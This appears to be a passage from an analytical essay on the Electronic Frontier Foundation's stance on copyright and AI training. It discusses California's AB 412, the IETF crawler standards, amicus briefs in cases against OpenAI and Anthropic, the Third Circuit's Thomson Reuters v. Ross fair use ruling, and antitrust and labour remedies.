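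EFF's objection is practical. According to Mullin (2026), in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible*, the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list for checking a dataset. Some owners can register a work without depositing a publicly viewable copy, as software companies do with private code. Mullin expects the burden to entrench the largest companies. His criticism is convincing against a duty to match every item against the register, but weaker against disclosure in general, because a developer could list the datasets and main websites it used without searching any register. The EU's AI Act already requires a public summary of training content.

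In July 2025, legislators postponed the bill until 2026. EFF was still opposing it before a California Senate committee in June 2026. Its final outcome is unclear. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives 30 September as the governor's deadline for signing, and if the bill failed, its supporters would have to introduce a new one.

The plaintiffs in Mosaic want a stronger rule. As EFF describes it, a developer would lose the fair use defence unless it had licensed or lawfully acquired every copy in its dataset. EFF replies that open collections scraped from the web inevitably contain some infringing material, so the rule would apply even to researchers who had no part in compiling them. It also borrows an example from a leading copyright treatise, in which a reporter lies to get a politician's private papers. Few people would want the law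 to suppress what she found.

The Copyright Alliance argues for a narrower rule, that *knowingly* using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. This rule would spare a student who downloaded Common Crawl in good faith, but not a company that chose a pirate library to save money. EFF's brief answers the absolute rule much better than it answers this one.

Plaintiffs have also brought claims under Section 1202, the provision on attribution information that the Ninth Circuit declined to broaden in September 2026. Damages start at $2,500 per violation, so claims over a training set could reach enormous sums. McSherry and Noble had urged a narrow reading in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025), which supported OpenAI and other defendants.

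### Technical rules for crawling the web

Technical standards may also give website owners control over training. Sites already use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on two sets of rules for bots that visit websites. One working group, AI Preferences, wants a common vocabulary so that a site could, for instance, allow search but refuse training. Another, Web Bot Auth, is developing ways for bots to prove their identity cryptographically.

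Noble criticized parts of both projects in June 2026. She accepts that AI bots can overload websites and supports Web Bot Auth's efforts to prevent that. But she worries that sites could admit only approved bots and charge for approval, which would exclude archivists, researchers and start-ups. Sites could do this without owning the copyright. A forum, for example, could refuse access to its users' posts, even for purposes that copyright law permits.

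CADE's *IETF tackles AI scraping with new standards* explains that compliance with the preference signals would be voluntary unless a law required it. Open Future (2026) reports that some participants feared such a law, because a binding "no" could override copyright exceptions and accessibility laws. The fear is realistic in the EU, where owners can already reserve their rights against commercial data mining by machine-readable means. But a more precise vocabulary might keep some pages open, because a publisher that can refuse only training has less reason to block every crawler.

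Before its November 2025 meeting in Montreal, the IETF described the draft vocabulary as a proposal without consensus. Noble wrote in June that EFF and its allies had so far held off some of the most dangerous proposals, but both groups were still at work. This dispute is about policy rather than fair use, so a court victory for OpenAI would not settle it.

### Who would lose access

On 30 October 2026, EFF filed a brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York litigation. Announcing the brief, McSherry and Noble wrote that the case affects billions of people who have no part in it, including researchers, artists, activists, journalists and people with disabilities. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November and had yet to rule on fair use.

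EFF's Mosaic brief has the most detailed examples. Be My AI uses OpenAI's models to describe images for blind people. More than 40 California news organisations used OpenAI's models to build a searchable database of about 1.5 million pages of police misconduct and use-of-force records. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon built a system on GPT-4 that plans and performs experiments. The Concord brief adds that people who can't easily hold a brush can make pictures by voice, and that blind readers often find AI summaries easier to use than websites.

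These benefits are real, but most of the examples depend on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among the companies most able to afford licences. A licensing requirement would be more likely to leave such users with higher prices or a worse model than with no model. The people who might lose access altogether are those who build their own tools, such as a university group mining journal articles or a nonprofit training an open model for a neglected language.

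In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider the public benefits of copying, so these examples belong in a fair use case. But they can't show who should pay for those benefits, which is a policy question. In its brief, EFF praises ProPublica for using an OpenAI model to examine thousands of science grants that Senator Ted Cruz had called "woke", but Hendrix lists ProPublica among the organisations backing the plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation.

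## The link to monopoly and to public access to the law

Stoltz's older work dealt with copyright owners who controlled something other than creative expression, such as the text of a law or a customer's choice of phone network. His argument about AI has the same structure, but the earlier disputes were easier for his side.

### Safety codes, phones and council meetings

The longest of these disputes concerned safety codes. Private organisations write standards for things like electrical wiring and fire protection, and governments often make the standards binding by citing them in a law or regulation. In 2013, ASTM (formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials) and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that had bought such standards, scanned them and posted them online. Stoltz was one of the EFF lawyers who defended the nonprofit. The standards bodies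 controlled the price and format of rules that people could be punished for breaking. They let people view many of the rules free on their websites, but not download or print them.

In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting the standards was fair use, though it did not hold that a standard loses its copyright by becoming law. The standards bodies had argued that they fund their work by selling copies. That is a serious argument, since somebody has to pay for the next edition, but the standards bodies had no economic analysis showing that Public Resource had cost them sales in about 15 years of posting standards.

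UpCodes, a start-up that posts building codes and sells tools for working with them, is closer to a commercial AI developer than Public Resource, which charges nothing. ASTM sued UpCodes too, and in 2024 a trial judge in Philadelphia refused to order the standards off the site while the case continued. ASTM appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. In April 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument for June 11 in 1st appeal* (2026) linked the court's recent fair use decision in UpCodes to the Ross case described below. Both sides in Ross filed extra briefs about the decision in May.

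The 1998 law that contains Section 1202 also bans breaking digital locks. Phones run on copyrighted software, so wireless carriers could invoke the ban against customers who unlocked a phone to use it on another network. An exemption for newly bought phones ended in January 2013. Stoltz wrote for EFF that month that carriers were more likely to sue businesses that unlock and resell phones than to sue individual customers. The ban therefore threatened the second-hand market and switching between networks, and had little to do with software piracy. Congress restored the exemption in 2014.

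In the Channel 781 dispute, voters lost access to a critic's clips just before an election because the station controlled the council recordings. EFF's clients are suing under a rule that penalises knowingly false claims of infringement.

Stoltz's antitrust writing focuses more on technology companies. When the Justice Department sued Google over its power in search in October 2020, he wrote that the case could be the most important competition case against a technology company since the 1998 suit against Microsoft. The government alleged that Google paid to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and that this kept rivals from reaching enough users to improve.

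AI developers lack some advantages that Stoltz's side had in the copyright disputes, none of which involved copying novels. The codes were law, the phone owners wanted to use what they had bought, and the council recordings involved almost no creativity.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The Ross case involves both monopoly and public access to the law, because Thomson Reuters, a leading publisher of legal information, sued an AI start-up that wanted to compete with it. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search for judicial opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each one.

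Three University of Toronto students founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to build a tool that would answer lawyers' plain-English questions with passages from judicial opinions. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

Ross already had about ten million opinions, but it needed examples of good answers to train its tool. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages that the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross trained its tool on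 the memos, but the tool showed customers only passages from opinions, not headnotes.

Thomson Reuters, which had used the headnotes to train its own AI search function, sued in 2020. Ross closed the following year, citing the cost of the suit, but kept defending itself in court. It also brought an antitrust claim alleging that Thomson Reuters unlawfully tied its search tool to its database of public law so that customers had to take both. The court let the claim proceed, but Ross couldn't prove it.

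The trial judge was Stephanos Bibas, who normally sits on the Third Circuit. In 2023 he largely denied Thomson Reuters' motions and left fair use for a jury. EFF writes in its post on the case that he "initially ruled" the use fair, which overstates what Ross had won. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use, writing in *Memorandum Opinion* that "[w]isdom does not always find me" (Bibas, 2025).

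That ruling covered 2,243 of the 21,787 disputed headnotes, according to the ABA Journal, and left the rest for trial. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed considerably from the underlying opinions. Bibas checked them and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied.

EFF filed a brief for Ross in September 2025 with two library associations, the Internet Archive, Public Knowledge and Stoltz's old client Public.Resource.Org. LawNext's *No One Can Own the Law* (2025) lists Tori Noble as counsel, not Stoltz. EFF argued that headnotes merely restate points from opinions, so copyright shouldn't cover them. It also argued that even if copyright did cover them, fair use should still favour Ross because the material was factual and West had contributed little to it. The Free Law Project (2025), a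 nonprofit that publishes court records, warned that a broad copyright would block new companies and nonprofits from building legal research tools.

Nine briefs supported Thomson Reuters, from film studios and news media among others, according to Briefly's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis*. The support of LexisNexis, Westlaw's best-known rival, is the most relevant to an argument about competition. LexisNexis has its own headnotes to protect, and it presumably preferred a rule that protected both companies' headnotes to one that helped newcomers.

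Some of these supporters argued that Ross had damaged a market for licensing text to train AI, and that Thomson Reuters' refusal to license made no difference. Fair use law protects potential markets, and Bibas had accepted much the same point. But this reasoning is troubling for competition, because an established company could refuse to license to a rival and then count the lost licensing fee as harm.

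Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the argument on 11 June 2026 on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw. The judges ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September, in the first decision by a US appeals court on whether copying works to train AI is fair use.

The court held that the headnotes were original because editors had to choose which points to cover and how to explain them. It left open whether copyright would protect a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word. On fair use, Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes how each factor came out:

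- **Purpose:** Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Training was only a step towards a competing product.
- **Nature of the work:** This factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual.
- **Amount:** Ross said it had taken 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross hadn't needed any of them.
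- **Market:** Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

Ross did worse on appeal than it had before Bibas, who found that the third fair use factor, as well as the second, favored it. Its conduct didn't help its case, since according to Brinsa it had tried to log in to Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. This is a reasonable objection, since there are only so many ways to state a rule of law in a sentence or two. But the 2,243 headnotes differed from the opinions they summarised, which suggests the editors had some choice. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has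 asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, contending that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". The court doesn't seem to have ruled on that request yet.

The case supports Stoltz and Noble's warning about market power in that Thomson Reuters, the incumbent, refused a licence to Ross, a direct rival, and Ross closed before any court had decided whether it needed one. Even a favourable fair use ruling would have come too late. A compulsory licence, which Thomson Reuters couldn't have refused, might have saved Ross, so the case also supports the alternative that Crouch prefers.

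The Ross case is weaker as a case about access to the law. Public Resource's readers needed the exact text of the standards because that text was binding, whereas Ross already had the opinions. Thomson Reuters controlled a quick way of writing training questions. Ross's lawyers could have drafted the questions from the opinions, though that would have taken longer and cost more.

### How far the ruling reaches generative AI

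The Ross case is a poor guide to cases about chatbots. Ross's tool only returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing itself. Ross also pursued Westlaw's customers with a similarly priced product and advertisements comparing the two, and some law firms switched. Claude has many uses besides replacing song lyrics, so Anthropic has a much better claim to a new purpose. But a language model can produce endless text that competes with its training data, whereas Ross never produced text that competed with a headnote.

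The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) takes the copyright owners' view that the reasoning also threatens other developers.

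Two parts of the *Ross* ruling could help copyright owners in other AI cases. The court judged the copying by the purpose of the finished product, whereas EFF wants judges to consider training separately from what customers do with the model. The court also distinguished *Sega v. Accolade*, in which copying was the only way to reach unprotected material. Ross could have worked from free judicial opinions, and "ease is not a justification for copying". Owners may make the same argument against a developer who could have trained on openly licensed text such as the Common Pile. The developer's best answer is that such collections contain few recent books and little recent journalism, so a model trained only on them would be worse. A court would then have to decide whether that makes the copying necessary.

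### Remedies other than copyright

EFF doesn't deny that AI can harm creative workers or that a few companies may dominate it. In its series on AI and copyright, EFF prefers to address those problems through antitrust enforcement, open-source AI, privacy law and worker protections.

The Google case that Stoltz welcomed in 2020 gives some idea of what antitrust can do. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. The order covers user data, which the FTC's staff saw as a barrier to entry and which no fair use ruling would open up. But the order came nearly five years after the complaint, and Google appealed, whereas Ross shut down less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it.

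Labour protections have worked faster in at least one industry. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which Hollywood studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. Novelists, illustrators and freelance journalists have no such contract. Most are independent contractors, and they could be breaking antitrust law if they agreed on a common price. Many of the people asking for licences would therefore need new legislation before EFF's preferred remedies could help them.

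EFF also rejects copyright as the remedy because artists often wouldn't keep the new rights. Publishers and labels have more bargaining power, so they could demand those rights in their standard contracts. Cory Doctorow, an adviser to EFF, and the law professor Rebecca Giblin make a similar argument in their book *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022). If a musician must sign a label's contract to reach an audience, the label can usually take any new right she is given.

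Deals so far show that the split depends on the contract. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a three-year AI licence for $5,000 a book, split equally with the publisher, and let them refuse. The *Bartz* settlement also split payments for trade books equally by default, which would leave an author about $1,550 of the $3,100 before lawyers' fees. In the same year as the HarperCollins offer, academics complained that Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to their work without asking. So EFF is right that publishers take a large share and sometimes leave authors no say, but wrong if it means that authors get nothing. A law could protect authors' share, for instance by requiring that they be paid directly, as some countries do for library lending.

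### The charge of siding with large technology companies

EFF's filings tend to favour rich defendants. It has supported Anthropic against the music publishers, and OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. It filed in the Mosaic case jointly with Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners have included Amazon, Apple and Google. Perhaps the most awkward example is from April 2025, when EFF urged a judge to refuse authors an early win over Meta's torrenting of pirated books, as Bloomberg Law's *Digital Rights Nonprofit Defends Meta's Pirated Books Use for AI* (2025) reports. EFF told the court not to let "the tail of Meta's alleged BitTorrent use" wag the dog, meaning that a side issue shouldn't decide the larger question of fair use.

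Stoltz is counsel on the Concord brief but not on the brief with Chamber of Progress. He supports the case against Google, so it is hard to call him an ally of the industry.

EFF answers that fair use belongs to everyone. In a review of its work in 2025, it describes the real danger as "legacy gatekeepers" gaining the power to control AI. Courts usually make fair use law in cases against defendants worth suing, so a precedent that protects a university may well have to come from a case about Anthropic or Meta. The Ross brief also supports EFF's answer, because the defendant in that case was a defunct start-up and the plaintiff was the incumbent.

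This explains why EFF files in these cases, but not why it has to back the defendant. Sag defended much of the same law in Concord while supporting neither party. EFF could also have put more weight on the first fair use factor, which lets a court treat nonprofit research more generously than a commercial product. A ruling that covers everyone would save the largest companies the most money, because they face the largest claims.

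Some people who worry about monopoly reach the opposite conclusion about copyright. The FTC, whose staff EFF cites on barriers to entry, told the Copyright Office in October 2023 that training on protected works without the creator's consent might also be an unfair method of competition when the copying reduces the value of the creator's work or exploits her reputation. This was a warning about enforcement, not a finding, but the Concord brief would have represented the agency's views more fairly if it had mentioned it.

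Pomeroy's proposal that news publishers organise for fair payment comes from a similar concern. A local newspaper has almost no leverage over Google, which can train on the paper's articles and also sends it many of its readers. Joint bargaining would probably need an exemption from antitrust law, and EFF opposed a bill to grant news publishers one, partly because it feared the bill would lead to charges for linking to articles. Pomeroy focuses on publishers' weak position against technology companies, while EFF focuses on how little power artists have against publishers. A freelance journalist can suffer from both problems, since Google may underpay the newspaper and the newspaper may keep whatever Google pays.
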